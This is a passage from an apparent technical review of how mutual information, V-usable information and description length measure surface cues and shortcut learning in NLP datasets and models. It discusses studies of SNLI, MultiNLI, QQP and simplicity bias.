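where the loss is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true partner. The loss cannot be negative, so with 32 candidates the estimate can never exceed 5 bits. If the two codes actually share 13.3 bits, the estimator needs at least 10,000 candidates to show it.

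McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every estimator of a certain kind. Suppose a method computes a lower bound from N samples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the underlying distribution. Then, with at least 96% probability, the bound it reports is no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

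For 10,000 samples, this is 34 bits, and for a million it is 47. Certifying 200 bits would take about 10²⁹ samples.

The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If all the texts in a sample of N are different, the population might be infinite, or it might contain only some multiple of N² texts. Either population could plausibly produce such a sample, so a safe lower bound has to allow for the smaller one, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant.

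The limit does not rule out good estimates when researchers can make assumptions about the distribution or do not need a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The result may be too high or too low, but in their experiments on synthetic data it did better than existing lower bounds.

Information about a yes-or-no cue is at most 1 bit, so sample size is much less of an obstacle to estimating it. Researchers can train a classifier to predict from Z whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The cue's entropy minus the classifier's expected loss on new text is a lower bound on I(Z;C). But if the model gives every text a different vector, I(Z;C) equals the cue's full entropy. Models then differ only in how much of that information a given kind of classifier can extract, which V-information measures.

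### Estimates for language models

Recent studies of language models still have to choose how to make the information finite. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which describes training as lossy compression, quantises the vectors for individual tokens so that similar vectors can count as the same. It then compares the entropy of all the quantised vectors with the entropy that remains once the token is known, or once the token and up to three preceding tokens are known. This is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that nothing is lost, because quantising can make the slightly different vectors of two contexts identical.

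*FlowNIB* (2025) compares unidirectional and bidirectional language models. It normalises its estimates by the number of dimensions, which puts models of different widths on a common scale but also means that two models could get different scores even if both identify every text.

*IBNorm* (2025) estimates how much information each layer retains from the layer before it during the training of two small language models, with 124 and 130 million parameters. It calls this amount "task-nuisance information", which is misleading because the amount also includes everything the layer retains about the target. *IBNorm* also tracks the predictive information minus this amount. If each layer depends on the target only through the previous layer, this difference is the negative of the superfluous information, so it is closer to the quantity of interest here.

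### Tracking mutual information to detect shortcuts

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, propose using I(X;Z) as a warning sign during training. They expect I(X;Z) to fall when a network learns a shortcut, because the shortcut lets the network compress more. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues assumed the opposite, that deeper features take less information to encode than shortcuts do.

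In their main experiment, Adnan and colleagues trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They added a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in the training set, so the patch alone was enough to classify a digit. I(X;Z) rose at first and then fell sharply, and the loss on digits without patches began to increase at about the time the fall began. A map of which pixels most affected the prediction confirmed that the network relied mainly on the patch.

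They then varied the share of even digits with the patch from 50% to 100%. The larger the share, the lower I(X;Z) was at the end of training. But I(X;Z) showed no comparable fall during training when some even digits lacked the patch. An experiment with photographs gave a similar result. The task was to classify faces as male or female, using images in which all the men had black hair and all the women had blonde hair. I(X;Z) levelled off with this shortcut, whereas it kept rising to a higher value without it.

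These values are upper bounds for an idealised ensemble of infinitely wide networks, where the noise comes from differences in the networks' random starting weights. Adnan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and did not test the method on a finite network or on text.

The warning sign also depends on a comparison with training on data that lack the shortcut, and engineers rarely have such data. Without it, a low I(X;Z) could mean only that the task is easy. If the patch were a legitimate marking that always identified even numbers, the curve would look the same, and relying on the patch would be correct.

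Text cues are often much weaker than the patches. Even when only half the even digits have a patch, the patch provides about 0.31 bits about the label, assuming odd and even digits are equally common, while negation in MultiNLI provides about 0.04 bits. The closest textual equivalent of the full patch is the marker in Zhou and colleagues' artificial strings, and I(X;Z) might fall noticeably if a classifier relies on it. Relying on negation would probably change I(X;Z) very little, because the classifier must still use other evidence for the 93% of hypotheses without negation.

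## How much of a dataset's label information lies in surface cues?

Mutual information counts everything an input reveals about the label, whether or not any model could extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define V-information to count only what models of a given kind can extract. V is a family of models, such as all linear classifiers, or all the versions of BERT that different weights would produce. Each model f in the family assigns a probability f[x](y) to label y after reading input x, and can also make a prediction from a blank input, ∅. The definitions are

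H_V(Y) = min E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

H_V(Y|X) = min E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where each minimum is over the models in V. V-information is therefore how much the family's lowest achievable average loss falls when its models can read the input. It can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include models that ignore the input. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

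Encrypted text shows the difference between mutual information and V-information. Suppose someone encrypts every sentence pair in SNLI. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the originals, so the encrypted pairs have the same mutual information with the labels as before. A fine-tuned language model would do little better than guessing, so their V-information is close to zero. Decrypting the pairs restores their V-information. Mutual information can't rise in this way, because processing an input can't add information about the label.

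Suppose a premise and a hypothesis each independently contain a negation half the time, and the label is "contradiction" when exactly one of them does. Together, the two negation features have 1 bit of mutual information with the label. A linear classifier that receives them as two separate inputs can extract none of it, while a network that can combine them extracts the full bit.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. The limit McAllester and Stratos proved applies to methods that must work for any distribution and any way of extracting the information. Xu and colleagues fix the family of models in advance and prove that, for simple families, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The guarantee is weaker for more complex families, such as networks as large as BERT.

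### Fine-tuning with and without the text

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) turn the definition into a procedure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the texts and labels, and a second copy on the same labels with every text replaced by an empty string. The second copy can learn only how common each label is. They then subtract the first copy's average loss on held-out examples from the second's.

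The same two models give a value for each example, the pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the model trained on blanks and g′ is the model trained on texts. With three equally common labels, g assigns each a probability of one third. If g′ assigns 90% to the correct label, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If g′ assigns it 5%, the PVI is −2.74 bits, meaning that the prediction would have been better without the text. The average PVI over all examples is the V-information, which in this case can't exceed 1.58 bits.

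Examples with very low PVI are often mislabelled. For example, one SNLI pair labelled "entailment" has a premise that describes a laughing woman and the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing." Its PVI is −7.9 bits. PVI values for SNLI have correlations above 0.8 between models. For CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that contains less usable information, the correlations are 0.40 to 0.65.

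Imperfect training tends to make a dataset look less informative than it is. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models for ten passes through SNLI, test accuracy fell only slightly from its peak, but estimated V-information fell to its lowest level, because the models became less certain of correct answers before they started getting them wrong.

### Half of SNLI's usable information is in the hypothesis

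To find where the information lies, Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the procedure with altered versions of the text. The table shows BERT's average PVI, in bits, for the examples with each label.

| Label | Full text | Words in random order | Hypothesis only | Premise only | Only words that both sentences share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 | 0.415 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 | 0.177 |
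| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 | 0.298 |

The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so averaging down a column gives approximately the V-information of that input, which is 1.19 bits for the full text and 0.57 bits for the hypothesis alone. The average for a single label is not V-information, because the models were trained on all three labels. A dataset of only entailments would have no V-information, since its label would be certain without the text.

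A BERT model that reads only the hypothesis can extract nearly half as much label information as one that reads both sentences. Negation words account for only part of this information. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* describes a similar habit among crowd workers, who wrote entailments by replacing specific words with general ones. For example, "A dog runs in a field" becomes "An animal is outside", so phrases such as "an animal" predict entailment.

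BERT loses only about 6% of the usable information in SNLI when the words are shuffled, which shows that the dataset contains few pairs like the HANS example with the president and the doctor, where word order decides the answer. The other 94% is not necessarily superficial, because a model can still use differences in word meaning, such as "sleeping" in one sentence and "running" in the other.

Adding up the columns also doesn't show how much information each source contributes. The hypothesis and the shared words overlap, so some information is counted twice. Measuring the premise alone, by contrast, understates its contribution. It is useless by itself because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, but adding it to the hypothesis roughly doubles the usable information.

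### What one input adds to another

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define a conditional version for such cases. It measures what X adds for a model that already has B:

I_V(X→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,X)

To estimate what X adds to B, researchers train one classifier on B alone and another on B and X together, then compare their losses. On SNLI, with the hypothesis as B and the premise as X, the two together provide about 1.19 bits of V-information about the label and the hypothesis alone provides about 0.57, so the premise adds about 0.62 bits. Subtracting the hypothesis's separate V-information from the premise's would give −0.57 bits, which doesn't measure what the premise adds.

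Hewitt and colleagues used conditional V-information to study what a language model's internal vectors add to the words. ELMo first gives each word a fixed vector that ignores context, then computes two layers that use context. Subtracting the information in the fixed vector from that in each contextual layer left 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the fixed vector instead gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word alone already provided. For named entities, the conditional values were 0.25 and 0.24 bits, averaged over all words. These values directly measure what context adds to a memorised name, at least for the linear classifiers they used.

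Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional measure to a dataset of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. BERT could extract 0.724 bits of information about the label from the full posts. After the researchers deleted everything except 50 hand-picked, potentially offensive words, mostly slurs and swear words, BERT could still extract 0.490 bits, about two thirds as much.

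Hostile tone seems to explain little of the information these words provide. The researchers used an off-the-shelf classifier to rate each post's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and gave BERT that rating along with the words. The words added 0.482 bits beyond what the rating provided, almost as much as they provided alone. A three-way rating is a crude measure of tone, so a better one might account for more.

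Neither figure shows that the words are spurious cues, since a slur is often part of what makes a post hateful. Deciding which informative words are spurious requires an assumption about how words and labels ought to be related. The figures can still help identify words to examine. For example, variants of slurs that are common within African-American English tended to indicate the "offensive" label, which Ethayarajh and colleagues take as support for earlier findings that such datasets are biased.

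### Task-specific information

Instead of measuring the information in surface features, one can measure what is left after accounting for them. Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, call this task-specific information. They train a small network on a few numbers computed from each text, such as the proportion of punctuation marks and of common words like "the" and "to". They also fine-tune BERT and two similar models on the full text and use the best one. Task-specific information is the difference between the losses:

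TSI = loss from shortcut features − loss from full text

The table gives their estimates, converted from nats to bits. QQP is a set of question pairs from the website Quora, labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Labels | Highest possible value | TSI beyond punctuation and common words | TSI beyond word overlap as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 3 | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
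| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | – |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | – |
| QQP | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI involves about 2.2 times as much task-specific information as QQP. Part of that gap comes from MultiNLI's third label, which raises the maximum possible value. As a share of each dataset's maximum, the figures are 62% for MultiNLI and 45% for QQP, a ratio of about 1.4.

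They also conclude that models rely more on punctuation and common words in QQP than in MultiNLI, but this doesn't follow. A low value can mean that the shortcut features predict the label well, but also that the full-text model predicts it badly or that there was less uncertainty to begin with.

The choice of shortcut features matters because any cue left off the list counts as task-specific. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left negation words out of their set of common words, so negation, the best-known spurious cue in MultiNLI, contributes to the dataset's task-specific information.

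### A problem in the derivation

Zhu and colleagues identify the difference in losses with I(Y;X_t), where X_t is the part of the text that matters for the task and X_s is the shortcut part. Their derivation assumes that X_s and X_t are independent. It also uses a factorisation that holds if they are independent among texts with the same label. Together, these assumptions give

p(y|x) = p(y|x_s) p(y|x_t) / p(y)

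The formula can give probabilities that don't add up to 1 across all the labels. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the shortcut and the content each make "same meaning" 90% likely on its own. The formula then gives that label a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.62.

The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let π be the overall probability of one of two labels, a its probability given the shortcut, and b its probability given the content. The two labels' probabilities add up to 1 only if

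ab/π + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − π) = 1

which simplifies to

(a − π)(b − π) = 0

So for every text, either the shortcut or the content must leave the label's probability unchanged. Because the two are independent, any shortcut can occur with any content. If even one value of the shortcut shifts the probability, no content can shift it, so one of the two must carry no information about the label.

Three of the four datasets have two labels, and the estimates for QQP directly conflict with the assumptions. Adding word overlap to the shortcut features lowered the estimate from 0.45 to 0.33 bits, so those features do predict the label. Under the assumptions, the content should then be useless for predicting the label, and the estimate should be zero.

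With three labels, the shortcut and the content can both be informative, but only in unusual combinations. For instance, if the labels are equally common, the shortcut could help distinguish entailment from contradiction as long as the content only helped separate neutral pairs from the other two kinds. This division of information does not fit natural language inference well.

Fortunately, the measure itself does not need either assumption. The shortcut features can be computed from the text, so the definition of conditional mutual information gives

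H(Y|X_s) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X_t|X_s)

Task-specific information is what the rest of the text adds about the label once the shortcut features are known. It can be much smaller than I(Y;X_t). In the toy example where F matches the label 95% of the time, F holds 0.714 bits about the label but adds only 0.298 bits beyond the cue C. F and C share the other 0.416 bits, and the measure counts them all toward the cue. If C always matched the label, task-specific information would be zero, even if a reader could answer every example correctly from the meaning alone.

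The estimate also has a practical weakness, because the two losses come from different families of models. If the small network fails to extract all the label information in the shortcut features, its loss is too high and the task-specific information is overestimated. Zhu and colleagues measured such errors on artificial data and found the loss within 0.04 nats of the true conditional entropy in 99.5% of cases. But those datasets had at most ten yes-or-no inputs, so the result is weak evidence about errors on real text. Fine-tuning the same model on both inputs would at least make the difference a conditional V-information for a single family.

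### What a model could use and what it does use

These measures describe the best model in a family for a given input. BERT trained on hypotheses alone can extract 0.57 bits of label information from them, but BERT trained on full sentence pairs is a different model and may get its answers in another way.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on SNLI ignore the premise. A RoBERTa model trained only on hypotheses was right 70% of the time, and one trained on full pairs was right 91% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger selected pairs that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had classified correctly, then rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush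 green field, and the new one puts her in the Sahara.

The full-pair model classified about 73% of the edited SNLI pairs correctly, so it usually followed the premise even though the hypothesis had not changed. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model may rely on signs that a worker wrote the hypothesis to be neutral, but entailment may also just be harder to recognise in these pairs.

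Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a similar test. They replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model's earlier answer of entailment or contradiction changed. For models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, the answer changed only 47% to 82% of the time.

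On three reading comprehension datasets, models changed their answers more than 95% of the time when they should have. Yet on the same datasets, predicting the answer from only part of the input was 32 to 71 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Strong cues in a dataset therefore don't reliably indicate that models trained on it neglect the rest of the input.

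Two models with the same architecture and accuracy can differ in how much they use the premise. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model, on MultiNLI with and without extra pairs that combined a hypothesis with a random premise. Both versions were 89.3% accurate on ordinary data. When given a random premise in place of the original, the version trained without the extra pairs changed its answer 71.5% of the time, and the other 99.7%. A model could still pass this test by relying on word overlap, since random pairs share few words.

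A model can also depend on parts of its input that give it hardly any usable information. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained small language models to predict the next word from a long passage. When they deleted everything but the nouns from the more distant part of the passage and trained a new model on the result, it lost only 20% of the usable information that part had provided about the first words after it. A model trained on ordinary text had never seen passages without the deleted words, and it did much worse when they were removed only at test time, even though they had added little information.

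### Larger models

Fine-tuning two copies of a very large model takes a lot of compute. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use two prompts instead, one with a few labelled examples and the other with the same labels but blank texts. They tried this on models with up to 175 billion parameters.

Values obtained by prompting are less dependable than those from fine-tuning. Across different choices of prompt examples, the average correlation was 0.55, and in 23% of cases it was below 0.3. The scale of the values is also inaccurate. For GPT-3 on MultiNLI, correctly classified pairs averaged 2.57 bits, although a text can contribute at most about 1.58 bits when the blank prompt yields the true label frequencies. With the blank prompt, GPT-3 evidently assigned many correct labels probabilities far below those frequencies. Lu and colleagues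 advise comparing values with one another instead of interpreting each one on its own.

*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) applies PVI to longer outputs by computing it from the probability of a whole answer. It treats fine-tuning examples with low PVI as difficult, and compares this measure of difficulty with others.

Stronger models make it harder to find surface cues by testing on partial inputs. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models are surprisingly accurate on multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer choices, and that some of their strategies are legitimate. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine as choices. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could infer that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that.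 Both routes count equally as usable information in the choices, so *BenchMarker* has models guess the question and uses another model to check whether the guess matches the original.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, changed the label instead of the input. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select products listed on Etsy, an online marketplace, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict those decisions from the listings. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than earlier ones, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use. Frey and Ethayarajh caution that fine-tuning models this large is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in the family.

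Using a model's own decisions as labels comes closer to measuring what that model responds to. But a phrase can predict GPT-5-mini's choices without influencing them, for example if sellers who use it also describe their products more fully. Testing whether the phrase influences a decision would require changing the phrase and seeing whether the decision changes.

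## Why do models learn a simple cue before a better one?

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, a pattern called simplicity bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which image networks could use either of two equally predictive features. The networks usually came to represent the feature that a linear classifier could more easily decode from the untrained network. In some cases, they relied on a feature linearly related to the label even though a nonlinearly related feature predicted the label better.

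Mutual information can't explain why models learn a simple cue first, because it measures only how well a feature predicts the label. V-information excludes features that a given family of models can't extract, but it doesn't measure how many examples the models need to learn the others. Description length adds the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to correct its errors, so a simple cue can give a shorter total than a more predictive feature that takes more bits to describe.

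### A code in two parts

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same N texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can first send a model that predicts labels from texts, then use its predictions to encode the labels. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the whole message takes

L(model) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The second part is the model's cross-entropy loss, summed over the examples. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one with the shortest total. The first part has a fixed length and the second grows with the number of examples, so the best model depends on how much data there is.

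In the toy example, suppose it takes 100 bits to describe a model that uses the negation cue C and 2,000 bits for one that uses the content feature F. These costs are invented for illustration. The losses are the earlier ones for F at 95%, 0.469 bits per example with C and 0.286 with F. The two totals are equal when

100 + 0.469 N = 2,000 + 0.286 N

which gives N ≈ 10,400. With fewer examples, the cue gives the shorter message, although it is the worse predictor.

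That comparison leaves out two candidates, a model that ignores the text and one that uses both features. If the bits needed for C and F add together, the totals are as follows.

| Examples | Ignore the text | C only | F only | C and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 147 | 2,029 | 2,117 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 569 | 2,286 | 2,271 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,790 | 4,864 | 3,812 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 47,000 | 30,640 | 19,215 |

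F alone never gives the shortest message. Adding C to a model that already uses F takes another 100 bits but saves 0.115 bits per example, so it shortens the message after about 870 examples. C alone therefore gives the shortest message between about 190 and 6,700 examples, and C with F gives the shortest beyond that. Adding F limits the damage if C later stops predicting the label, but more data never removes C from the model.

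If F always matched the label, C would add nothing, so the learner would drop C once F alone overtook it, after about 4,050 examples. If F matched the label only 75% of the time, F alone would never overtake C, and adding F to C would become worthwhile only after about 28,600 examples.

The same arithmetic may explain why models use weak cues. Negation in MultiNLI provides only about 0.04 bits per sentence pair, but a cue that takes 100 bits to describe could save that many bits after 2,500 pairs, provided the model's other evidence doesn't already supply the same information.

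### Measuring a feature's cost by how long it takes to learn

Nobody knows how to write the shortest description of a trained network, and listing its millions of weights would usually take far more bits than the labels. Prequential coding, short for predictive sequential coding, avoids this problem by never sending the weights. In the procedure described in *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021), Alice sends Bob the network's architecture, the training method and the random seed, so that both can build the same untrained network. She encodes the first label with that network's prediction. Both then train on the label, and she encodes the next one with the improved network. By the last label, Bob has an identical copy of Alice's trained network.

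The message length is the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on the next label against the number of examples. In practice, researchers retrain the network only after each block of labels, because retraining after every label would take too long.

Part of this area is the loss that remains after training. The rest is the extra loss while the network was still learning, and it serves as an estimate of the model's cost:

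L(model) ≈ Σ (loss on example i when it arrives − final loss)

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures a model's description length by the same area. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to its final value, an area of 100 bits means the network takes about 380 examples to learn C, and an area of 2,000 bits means it takes about 5,600 to learn F.

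Calling this area the model's description length needs some justification, because Alice's message encodes only labels, not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the claim. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the extra loss is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights.

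One method subtracts the final network's loss on the training labels. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract its loss on new examples. If a network memorises 10,000 labels set by coin flips, it ends with almost no training loss, so the first method gives about 10,000 bits. The second gives about zero, because the network has learned nothing that helps with new examples. The second method comes closer to measuring what we want to know about a feature.

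A cue's description length depends on the network and how it is trained. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that any measure of a model's simplicity is relative to a description language, and that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias, the learner's preference among rules that fit the data. In prequential coding, the untrained network and its training method serve as the description language. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews several definitions of a simple feature, including that a small network can learn it and that its decision boundary needs few linear pieces.

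This makes the explanation look circular, since it amounts to claiming that networks first learn what they learn fastest. But experiments can test whether the difficulty of learning each feature, measured separately, predicts which feature a network will use when both are available and how much data it will need to switch.

### Predicted and observed switches

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ran this test on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. The images came from two environments, or data sources, each with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels.

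In the first scenario, 75% of the images came from an environment where low digits were green and high digits were red, and the rest came from one where the colours were reversed. Colour therefore matched the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape determined it. Colour is easier to learn, so the theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when data are scarce and switch to shape when they are plentiful.

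In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues also made the label disagree with the digit 15% of the time, and added a column of black and white pixels to the edge of each image. Each environment had its own set of 50 patterns for this column. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label with certainty. The theory predicts that a network will use shape at first, then switch to colour and the patterns once there are enough data to make the patterns worth learning.

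To measure the complexity of a feature, the researchers shuffled all the other features in the training data, so the network could learn only that one. They then trained networks on unshuffled datasets of different sizes. To find which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy.

The switches occurred in both scenarios. Across variants of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was less reliable, and they relied on shape for longer when there were more edge patterns to memorise.

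More data can therefore help or harm. It first favours replacing a simple shortcut with the robust feature, and later favours replacing the robust feature with a complicated one that works only in familiar environments. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a model. A comparable text classifier would recognise individual crowd workers by their style and learn each one's habits. If this added 50,000 bits to the model's description and saved 0.05 bits per sentence pair, it would shorten the total description only after a million pairs.

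The experiments used a small network with two hidden layers, and the theory treats the features as separable, with each candidate model using one kind of evidence and ignoring the rest. Real networks switched gradually, using both kinds near the switching point. The clean switches are probably also partly due to the experimental design, because in both main experiments the feature the network ended up using determined the label completely, so the other added nothing. When the content feature is right only 95% of the time, as in the toy example, the shortest message still uses the cue however many examples there are.

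### Extractability and counterexamples in language models

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had already used description length to predict the behaviour of fine-tuned language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They wanted to explain why fine-tuned BERT relies on word overlap, as RoBERTa did on HANS, even though a simple classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy.

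One proposal is that a model's reliance on a cue depends on two things. The first is how easy the content feature is to extract compared with the cue, measured as the prequential code length for detecting the cue divided by that for detecting the content feature. The second is the share of training examples that contain the cue without the content feature, and so have a label opposite to the one the cue predicts.

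Their first experiments used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the content feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as the cue, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the content feature was whether the first number equalled the last, the network still relied on the cue after training on many counterexamples.

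The code lengths were about 400 bits for the cue and 398,000 bits for the harder feature. Sending the 200,000 labels without any model would have taken only 200,000 bits, so the second figure can't be a minimum description length. Lovering and colleagues attribute such values to classifiers that overfitted the early blocks. The figures still rank the features by difficulty, and the argument relies only on that ranking.

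In the language-model experiments, models were trained to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in generated English text, using 20 pairs of a cue and a content feature. In one pair, the cue was a negation word and the content feature was whether the negation licensed the word "ever". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" both contain a negation, but only the first is grammatical.

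For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. The more extractable the content feature was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, and the weakest among the five models was −0.50. When the content feature was easier to extract than the cue, T5 learned to use it even when the two always occurred together in training.

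The two-part code accounts for this pattern. In a set of 2,000 sentences with no counterexamples, the cue and the content feature predict the labels equally well, so the feature that takes fewer bits to describe gives the shorter total code. Switching from the cue to the content feature saves about 142 bits on the labels if 1% of the sentences are counterexamples, and about 750 if 10% are. The content feature gives the shorter total code once this saving exceeds the extra bits needed to describe it. Description length can thus distinguish between features that have equal mutual information with the labels, but it favours the one with the shorter description, whether or not that is the one people want.

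Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not show that extractability causes a model's choice. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies their measure to GPT-2 and reports a similar preference when the model is trained with a reward instead of labels. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varies the other factor, the evidence, by planting cues, such as a year in the answer, in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

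Perez and colleagues applied the same measurement to datasets. Their method, Rissanen data analysis, compares the code length of a dataset's labels with and without some property of the text. The property counts as useful if it shortens the code. Compared with a code based only on how common each label is, encoding MultiNLI's labels took 75% as many bits when the words were shuffled and 50% when they were in order.

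Word order therefore accounted for half of the saving, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found that shuffling the words in SNLI removed only about 6% of the information usable by BERT. The two studies used different datasets and different measures. Perez and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples and counted the loss throughout learning, so a property that speeds up learning scores well even if a fully trained model could perform as well without it. They also found that logical words like "not" and "every" were particularly useful for MultiNLI, but code length can't show whether such words help because of their meaning or because of the crowd workers' habits.

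### How pretraining changes the costs

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes robust features easier to learn during fine-tuning, since the model has already learned much of what they require. They did not test this, but an experiment by Donoway and colleagues supports the general idea. By their measure, a model needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information for a target task when it had already learned a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation.

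In the toy example, if F took 200 bits to encode instead of 2,000, C with F would overtake C alone after about 670 examples instead of 6,700.

It can take very little training to bring out abilities that a model already has. *Bits That Count*, the companion paper to Donoway and colleagues' theory, reports that a few bits from a single example can be enough to reach much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

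But pretraining also makes surface cues easy to detect, so it can change a model's preference only if it helps the model detect content features by a larger amount. This seems to take a lot of text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They then fine-tuned each version on sentences where a grammatical feature and a surface feature always agreed. For example, the main verb ended in "-ing" exactly when the sentence contained "the". Finally, they tested each model on sentences where the two features disagreed to see which one it had adopted.

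Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features when only those features predicted the label, but they preferred the surface features when both predicted it. Only the published RoBERTa model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, favoured the grammatical features fairly regularly. Models with more pretraining also generally needed fewer counterexamples to change their preference, as Lovering and colleagues' account predicts.

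Code lengths shrink much earlier. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured how many bits it takes to encode linguistic labels given RoBERTa's vectors. Most of the reduction came within the first 100 million words of pretraining data, and sooner still for syntax. Perhaps small further reductions matter once a grammatical feature takes nearly as few bits to encode as a surface one. Code length may also fail to capture part of what makes a model prefer one feature over another.

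*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a separate theoretical argument for pretraining. It concludes that learning to predict hidden words makes a model more robust to spurious words. The argument assumes that a robust feature predicts the label perfectly, the same condition under which the toy model drops its cue.

The training objective can matter even without pretraining. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on sentences that fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. Across this and four similar tasks, only models trained to predict every word consistently learned the rule based on sentence structure. Models trained only to produce the answer often failed to learn it. One plausible reason is that a grammar that captures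 the structure reduces the bits needed to encode the whole sentence, but a model trained only on answers gains nothing from savings on the rest.

For the agreement task, the researchers also wrote a grammar for each rule and compared the grammars' posterior probabilities, which combine simplicity with fit to the data. This is equivalent to comparing two-part description lengths. The transformers tended to follow sentence structure when the structural grammar was more probable, and failed to follow it in a case where that grammar was not more probable. Of these language experiments, this one is closest to Marty and colleagues' test, though it predicts which rule a model will learn and not how many examples the model will need before it switches rules.

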